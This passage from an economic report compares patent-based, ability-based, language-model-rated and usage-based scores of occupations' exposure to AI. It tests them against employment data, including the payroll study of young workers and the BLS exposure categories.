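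The pattern is different for papers. China and the United States published similar numbers of papers on generative AI, but other researchers cited the American papers far more.

### Which errors change the ranking of occupations

Some of these biases affect how exposed jobs appear overall, and others change which jobs appear most exposed. Suppose 30 of 100 AI patents resemble a laboratory technician's tasks and 10 resemble a translator's. Measuring exposure as a share of patents, as Webb did, gives the technician a score of 0.30 and the translator 0.10. If half the patents of each kind were missing, the scores would be the same, at 15/50 and 5/50.

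Now suppose that the 100 patents leave out only 40 inventions, which companies published openly or kept secret, and that all 40 resemble the translator's tasks. Including them would give the technician a score of 30/140, or 0.21, and the translator 50/140, or 0.36. Missing inventions can therefore reverse the order of the scores when they are concentrated in one kind of work, although they leave relative scores unchanged when they are spread evenly.

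| Source of error | Effect on the overall level | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Publication delay | Too low while AI is advancing | Large when inventors turn to a new kind of AI, otherwise small |
| Secrecy and open publication | Too low | Language-based work ranks too low |
| Limits on software patents | Too low | Office work ranks too low relative to work with machines |
| Defensive and subsidized filing | Too high | Small if spread evenly across fields |
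| Applications drafted with AI | Probably too high | Unknown |
| Definition of an AI patent | Either way | Including robots and control systems raises physical work |

Most published scores are relative, so errors in ranking are especially serious. Patent-based scores probably rank writers, programmers and clerical workers too low, because language models arrived late in the patent record, their developers patented little of the underlying work, and the law makes it hard to patent the use of existing AI in an office. In late 2025, the patent appeal board still upheld 86.8% of eligibility rejections in the technology center that handles business methods.

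More patents of the same kind would not correct this. Researchers can get some idea of how much this affects the scores by calculating them under several definitions of AI and checking which occupations keep the same rank. That test would reveal errors caused by the choice of definition, but not errors caused by inventions missing under every definition.

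## Checking patent-based scores against AI use and employment since 2022

If patent-based scores rank office and language work too low, the error should show up in comparisons with scores that don't use patents and with changes in employment since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### Scores that do not use patents

Felten, Raj and Seamans published the best-known ability-based score in 2021. They listed ten AI applications, including image recognition, translation and language modeling, and the 52 human abilities that O\*NET uses to describe occupations, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) explains that they crowd-sourced ratings of how closely each application relates to each ability. An occupation scores high if it depends on abilities that many applications relate to.

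Eloundou and her co-authors, the OpenAI researchers whose study Webb mentioned, rated tasks instead. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model can do this by itself, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, point out that no data can settle whether 0.5 is the right weight for software that doesn't exist yet. They rated the tasks again with newer models and found fewer exposed workers than Eloundou did at a weight of 0.5, but more when they counted only tasks that scored 1.

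Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (*Follow the money*, 2026) used startups as evidence of where AI is heading. They gave a language model the descriptions of AI startups funded by the accelerator Y Combinator and asked whether each product matched O\*NET's short summary of each occupation. Each occupation's score is the number of matching startups, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Two other scores use records of what people ask AI systems to do. Microsoft researchers matched conversations with its Copilot assistant to work activities, and also took account of how well Copilot did them. Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic built an observed exposure score from Claude conversations and from requests that companies' software sends to Claude. Mouchel and colleagues give the formula for a single task:

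Observed exposure = *U* × *F* × *α*

*U* is 1 if the data contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, and 0 otherwise. *F* is 1 if Eloundou's rating of the task is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. *α* ranges from 0.5, if people only used Claude as an assistant, to 1, if they always handed the task over to it. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the time each task takes.

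Suppose a job has three tasks. The first takes half the worker's time, and people often use Claude for it and hand it over to Claude 40% of the time, so *α* is 0.7. The second takes 30% of the time and also appears often in the Claude data, but it adds nothing to the score because Eloundou rated it 0. The third takes 20% of the time and also adds nothing, because it appears fewer than 100 times. The job's observed exposure is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is high compared with the average occupation's score of 0.08. The maximum is 0.73.

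Because of *F*, observed exposure depends partly on Eloundou's ratings. A task that she and her co-authors rated 0 also scores 0 on observed exposure, however often people use Claude for it, so the two scores automatically agree to some extent.

### How closely the rankings agree

Rai compared the scores of Webb, Felten and Eloundou across 773 occupations. The table also gives the correlations between Felten's score and the two patent-based scores in *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution*. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

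| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Felten and Eloundou | 0.86 |
| Webb and Felten | 0.03 |
| Webb and Eloundou | −0.03 |
| Patents on digital technologies and Felten | 0.58 |
| Digital patents as a share of all patents, and Felten | 0.74 |

Ability ratings and language-model ratings agree in more than one dataset. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between Felten's score and a score for exposure to language models. Of the three scores Rai compares, Webb's is unrelated to the other two.

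Steele and Cruz's *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* shows how much the lists of most exposed occupations differ. Webb's top two are wastewater treatment operators and civil engineering technicians. Felten's are genetic counselors and financial examiners, and Eloundou's are telephone operators and telemarketers. Webb's scores are high for physical and scientific jobs and relatively low for the rest. Steele and Cruz suggest this is because inventors of robots and scientific instruments can get patents more easily than people who build products on top of a chatbot.

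Septiandri and colleagues' AI Impact score, which counts the tasks that closely resemble an AI patent, also looks unusual. Five of its ten most affected occupations are in health care, including cardiovascular technologists and neurologists. By contrast, when Steele and Cruz averaged five scores, health care practice was the field that best combined high pay with low exposure.

The correlations of 0.58 and 0.74 show that a patent-based score can agree with Felten's. Webb's does not, more likely because of which patents he chose and how he matched them than because he used patents.

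### Whether the scores that agree measure AI

Felten's and Eloundou's scores could agree because both measure exposure to AI well, or because both measure something else. Rai found that a single dimension accounts for about 88% of the variation in the ratings of AI applications behind Felten's score. For example, the ratings for image recognition and translation rank occupations in nearly the same order.

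That dimension looks like mental work. Felten's score has a correlation of 0.85 with an index of cognitive ability and −0.91 with one of manual ability, and Eloundou's has correlations of 0.70 and −0.83. Both scores are higher in better-paid occupations, but this relationship reverses when Rai controls for cognitive content. Webb's score has a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive content, and its modest relationship with wages does not reverse.

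This only weakly favors Webb's score, because random numbers would also be uncorrelated with cognitive content, and Rai notes that nobody has tested whether the score is valid in its own right. A link to mental work is not necessarily a fault, either. Language models do mental work, so a good measure of exposure to them should be higher for desk jobs. But a simple index of mental versus manual work might do nearly as well as the Felten and Eloundou scores.

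One way to choose between the scores is to compare their predictions with what happened. Acemoglu and three co-authors used three of the scores, including Webb's and Felten's, in a study of US job postings from 2010 to 2018. According to Steele and Cruz, Felten's score was somewhat better than Webb's at predicting which firms would advertise more AI jobs. Webb's patents came from roughly the same years as the postings, so the later arrival of language models cannot explain the difference.

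### Comparison with what people use AI for

*AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compared seven scores with Claude use in 586 occupations. The ordinary correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.36, so no score explained more than about 13% of the variation in use. Rank correlations were higher, from 0.49 to 0.64. The scores put occupations in roughly the right order but did not reflect how concentrated use was. Programmers and software developers alone accounted for more than 13% of all use.

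Webb's score was not one of the seven. Adhikari took the data from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, which combines several scores into one. The Budget Lab left Webb's out because it had so little in common with the others. Leaving it out makes the combined score more consistent, but if the other scores all measure mental work, their agreement is not evidence that they are accurate.

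The Copilot score had the weakest rank correlation with Claude use, at 0.49, although both are based on real conversations. This is partly because Adhikari measured each occupation's share of all Claude use, which also depends on how many people have that job. The two systems may also have different kinds of users. A patent-based score could therefore disagree with the Claude data and still be right about AI in general.

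Clerical workers used Claude much less than the scores predicted. Proofreaders, payroll clerks and data entry workers had high exposure scores but low use, which Adhikari attributes to rigid office systems, compliance rules and restrictions on tools. Webb's low ranking of office work looks less mistaken when compared with Claude use than with Eloundou's ratings, but it looks worse when compared with employment, because office jobs have declined most.

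### Six occupations

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) lists Copilot scores for 70 occupations, ranging from 0 to 0.49, beside the change in employment from 2019 to 2024. It also includes the probabilities of automation that Frey and Osborne (2017) estimated from O\*NET data and experts' judgments. Four of the occupations also appear near the top or bottom of the AI Impact ranking.

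| Occupation | AI Impact, from patents | Copilot score | Frey and Osborne's probability | Employment, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | Among the 20 lowest (preprint) | 0.40 | 0.99 | −51% |
| Proofreaders | Among the 20 lowest | 0.38 | 0.84 | −33% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | Tenth highest | 0.01 | 0.93 | +28% |
| Dredge operators | Second lowest | 0.00 | 0.92 | −34% |

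The AI Impact score was wrong about telemarketers and proofreaders. Both jobs consist of producing or checking language, and both shrank sharply. The table does not show that language models caused the decline, because its figures start in 2019, part of the decline came before ChatGPT, and telemarketing had other problems.

The scores for truck operators are harder to judge. Their AI Impact score is high, probably because of patents on self-driving vehicles, while their Copilot-based score is low because Copilot cannot drive a forklift. Each score may be right about the technology it measures. Employment of truck operators rose because warehousing grew, and firms may still automate the work later. Employment of dredge operators fell by a third even though they have almost no exposure to AI on either measure, so occupations can also shrink for other reasons.

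The scores disagree most clearly about lawyers. Felten's method gives them almost the same score as database administrators because both jobs need deductive reasoning and the ordering of information. In the startup index, database administrators score about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05. Fenoaltea and colleagues attribute the gap to the ethical stakes of legal work, which make it less attractive to automate. When Webb checked eight kinds of legal work, only one scored above zero. Lawyers' employment has grown faster since 2023 than it did before, so the low scores have matched employment better so far. This may be because a high score can also mean that AI helps lawyers do more.

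Webb's score was useful as a warning about computer programmers. They scored 1.96 standard deviations above average in the Brookings table, and they now use Claude far more than their combined exposure score would predict. Their employment fell between 2023 and 2025. But employment also fell for web developers, who scored slightly below average in the same table, while it grew by about 2% a year for software developers.

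### Young workers

Webb found that people at the start of their careers were less exposed than older workers, and that exposure peaked at around age 40. The most detailed evidence on jobs since 2022 shows the opposite pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) studied monthly pay records for millions of workers up to September 2025, using data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States.

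"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" compares occupations by exposure to AI, using Eloundou's ratings and data on Claude use. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6% to 9%. In less exposed occupations, employment trends were similar for young and older workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then controlled for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as a fall in its sales. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs still fell relative to employment of those in the least exposed, by 16% according to the abstract and by 15 log points (about 14%) according to the introduction. Pay hardly changed, so firms seem to have adjusted by employing fewer young people.

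The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate work, while young workers' employment grew in occupations where people mostly used it as an assistant. This supports the distinction that Kogan and colleagues tried to draw between labor-saving and labor-augmenting patents. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues based their distinction on records of how people used Claude, which a forecaster would not have had in advance.

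The payroll data do not directly contradict Webb. He averaged the scores of the jobs that people of each age hold, while the payroll study compares young and older people in the same jobs. A single score for an occupation cannot predict a difference between its younger and older workers. The study also did not use Webb's scores, so it does not show what happened to young optometrists or chemical engineers.

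Even so, a forecaster relying on patents would have looked at older workers, the wrong age group. Liu and colleagues' historical estimates also pointed to older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace new graduates' book learning more easily than it replaces experience. Earlier machines made old skills obsolete, so workers' experience often lost its value.

### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

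Other researchers doubt that AI caused the change. Frank and four co-authors titled their 2026 paper *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. A Budget Lab study from October 2025 found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but according to Datamation (2025), the researchers wrote that the shift "predates the widespread introduction of AI in the workforce".

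Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, a summary of the same study, reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely moved in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

Total employment can stay stable while employment among young workers falls. Suppose a tenth of the workers in the most exposed jobs are aged 22 to 25. If their number falls by 6% while the number of older workers rises by 7%, total employment in those jobs still grows by 5.7%, so a study of all workers combined would not show the decline.

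Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their exposure measures did not predict young workers' employment before language models came into wide use, even during the pandemic. The decline among young workers in more exposed jobs appeared in late 2022 and early 2023. This timing is good evidence against a long-running trend, but it does not rule out other changes that began at about the same time.

Remote work is one alternative explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. In a 2026 study described by Steele and Cruz, Lambert and Schindler argue that it explains the fall better than AI does, because it makes juniors more expensive to train. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs that people can do remotely are largely the jobs that generative AI can do (the correlation is 0.7). Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their result holds when they leave out jobs suited to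 remote work, which weakens the remote-work explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Before ChatGPT, wages had already diverged between exposed and other jobs, and some researchers took this as an early sign of AI. Rai finds that the pattern nearly disappears after controlling for the jobs' cognitive content. Other trends that affect office workers, such as a correction after the 2021 hiring boom, could be mistaken for effects of AI in the same way.

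By contrast, a study of almost 22,000 firms by Ramp, a financial services company, and Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, found that those that spent most on AI increased their headcount by 10.2% over the next two years, mainly in entry-level jobs. Steele and Cruz doubt that AI caused this much growth, since average spending was only $33 a month per employee. Firms that are growing anyway may buy more software.

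The evidence from unemployment claims is also mixed. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes one dataset in which claims rose among highly exposed workers who were well educated or who worked in San Francisco or in the technology sector. The dataset's creators warn that other economic factors could explain the pattern.

The strongest evidence is that firms have employed fewer young people in jobs where AI can do much of the work. The evidence for any effect on the total number of jobs is much weaker.

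### Scores against federal job counts

The newer scores have not predicted employment well so far, so their record does not yet provide a strong argument for replacing patents with them. In 2026 the economist Gad Levanon compared Felten's and Eloundou's scores with federal counts of employment by occupation through 2025. He measured each occupation's growth relative to that of the industries that employ it, so that a job would not appear to decline just because its industry was shrinking.

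Across 29 groups of white-collar occupations, employment growth from 2023 to 2025 had a correlation of +0.28 with Felten's score and +0.05 with Eloundou's. A score that predicted job losses should have a clearly negative correlation.

| Occupation | Yearly growth, 2015 to 2019 | Yearly growth, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |
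| Art and design workers | +2.8% | −2.7% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |
| Operations managers | +4.7% | +5.5% |

Levanon offers two explanations. One is that exposure scores do not distinguish jobs that AI replaces from jobs that AI makes more productive. The other is that the ranking is wrong because task lists leave out responsibility for outcomes. He argues that a job is vulnerable if someone can specify and check its output with little judgment. But he worked out this rule after seeing which jobs had declined, so it needs to be tested on later data. He predicts that employment of claims adjusters and cost estimators will start to decline within two to three years.

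Levanon's data cover only about 46% of employment, pool three years of surveys and include few effects from 2025. White-collar hiring was also slowing generally at the same time. He says that several of the clearest declines began before generative AI and that the technology probably accelerated them.

Broady and colleagues also found no simple link. Employment in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024, while in those with the lowest scores it fell by about 1%. Frey and Osborne's older estimates matched employment changes somewhat better. Employment rose by an average of 8% in the occupations they considered safe and fell by 3% in those they considered most at risk, but it fell by 6% in the middle group.

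Combining scores may help. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Frank and colleagues in which no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations. The researchers chose the weights to favor the most informative scores, so the combination too may fit past data better than it predicts future unemployment risk.

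The federal figures also allow a rough check on Liu and colleagues' projection, which drew on two centuries of patents. In their baseline, demand for clerical workers and technicians falls by 0.85% a year relative to production, transportation and construction workers. In Levanon's figures, clerical employment fell by almost 5% a year while production and transportation jobs were close to stable, so the relative decline was in the projected direction but several times faster.

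The projection for managers was a relative decline in employment of 0.59% a year, and so far their employment has grown. The projection covers the decade ahead, not 2023 to 2025, so it could still prove right. Its assumption that AI does tasks people can learn quickly fits the clerical decline but did not come from patents.

Webb's forecast is even harder to test this early. He projected that AI would reduce the ratio of high to low wages by 4% to 9% over about 30 years. If the effect built up evenly, the ratio would fall by 0.4% to 0.9% in the first three years, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in wages.

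### Following AI inside firms

Researchers can also find out what individual firms use AI for, rather than rely on patents or ratings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) does this with résumés and job postings from Revelio Labs. It keeps much of the approach of the patent studies by Kogan and colleagues, which three of its four authors had worked on.

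They used language models to find employees who were implementing AI and to extract from their résumés what the AI was for. They then measured how similar each application was to the O\*NET tasks of other workers at the firm, and assumed that a similar application replaces the task. They used the number of employees working on AI to estimate how intensively the firm used it. An accountant could therefore be highly exposed at one company and barely exposed at another, which Webb's scores cannot show.

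Like Liu and colleagues, Hampole and colleagues gave each job a mean exposure and a measure of how unevenly that exposure is spread over its tasks. Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and to grow faster anyway, so simply comparing them with other firms would confuse the effect of AI with these existing differences. Hampole and colleagues therefore predicted a firm's use of AI from the growth of AI staff at the companies it usually hires from. If an insurer often recruits from a retailer that has begun to build AI systems, some of those skills will reach the insurer whether or not it had planned to use AI.

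A job whose mean exposure was one standard deviation higher lost about 14% of its share of the firm's employment. When exposure was one standard deviation more uneven across a job's tasks, the job's share rose by 8%, apparently because workers moved to the tasks AI did not do. Firms also asked less often for the skills that AI had replaced. A one-standard-deviation increase in a skill's exposure reduced its share of the requirements in job postings by 4.5%.

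Within firms, employment in highly paid occupations fell by about 3.5% relative to the lowest-paid ones. But firms that used AI became more productive and hired more people, which largely offset the decline. Once the researchers included this growth, the most exposed jobs slightly increased their share of total employment. Less exposed jobs such as food preparation lost share because their employers used little AI and grew more slowly.

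The net effects account for about 14% of the variation in how occupations' employment shares changed, while the patent scores of Liu and colleagues account for about 2% of the variation in ten-year growth. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that data on adoption add information. The 14% figure does not measure forecasting accuracy, because the estimates come from the same years that they explain.

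The data from Hampole and colleagues end in 2023, so they mostly describe AI from before ChatGPT and are a useful check on Webb. They found that exposure was highest at about the 90th percentile of pay, and Webb had put the peak at the 88th. Webb's patent-based scores therefore seem to have captured who was exposed to the AI of the 2010s, at least by pay. The check is not fully independent, since both studies matched texts about AI with O\*NET tasks and could share errors.

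### What the Bureau of Labor Statistics chose

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorted 831 occupations into four categories of AI exposure, from low to very high. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* use five sources, none based on patents. Three are theoretical scores, by Felten, by Eloundou, and by Eisfeldt and colleagues, and two are observed scores, from Anthropic and Microsoft.

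BLS ranked the occupations on each source, then took each occupation's median rank on the theoretical scores and its median rank on the observed ones. It used a clustering program to group occupations with similar pairs of medians. An occupation is in the top category if AI could do or assist with a relatively large part of its work and people already use AI for some of it. BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks from the other sources because a source did not cover the occupation.

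The five sources are not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied Eloundou's rules with a different language model, and Anthropic's score excludes any task that Eloundou rated 0, so three of the five depend on Eloundou's definition of exposure. Felten's score also correlates closely with Eloundou's. If all five overstate the exposure of mental work, their medians will too.

The BLS categories are also out of date, even though they leave out patents. BLS notes that their theoretical sources describe AI as it was no later than mid-2023, three years before publication. It also warns that a high category is not a forecast of job losses and that the categories do not separate automation from assistance.

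### Faults of the method and changes in the technology

Some of the gap between Webb's scores and later events comes from the arrival of language models. Older scores that did not use patents have the same problem. Steele and Cruz found that Frey and Osborne's estimates and a 2018 survey-based score for machine learning had little in common with each other or with the newer scores. Anyone estimating exposure before 2020 had to guess what AI would be able to do.

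Felten's score looks like an exception because it came out before ChatGPT and still agrees with Eloundou's. Felten showed good judgment in including reading comprehension and language modeling among the score's ten applications. But if Rai is right, office work would have scored higher than other work whichever applications Felten had chosen, so the agreement with later ratings may be due more to luck than to foresight.

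Webb's scores for legal work contain both kinds of error. A change in the technology explains the score of zero for drafting documents. The failure to match electronic discovery with document review was a fault in the method and would have happened even without ChatGPT.

The AI Impact score also contains both kinds of error. Proofreaders probably scored low because few of the patents behind the score concern language, but matching addiction counseling to radiotherapy software would have been wrong in any year.

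Language models' ratings also have faults, so a patent score that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave Eloundou's instructions to three newer models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. In one analysis of counties, changing the model changed the estimated effect of AI from negative and significant to positive and insignificant.

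The same model can give the same task different ratings, while patent matching at least gives the same answer each time. When Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, raised the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, the rating changed for more than 20% of tasks.

A cleaner test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could apply Webb's matching method, unaltered, to AI patents published up to 2026. If proofreaders and customer service workers then moved up the ranking, the old patents would explain their earlier low scores. If they stayed near the bottom, the cause would be either the matching method or unpatented inventions. Applying a modern matching method to the patents Webb used in 2019 would help separate those two explanations.
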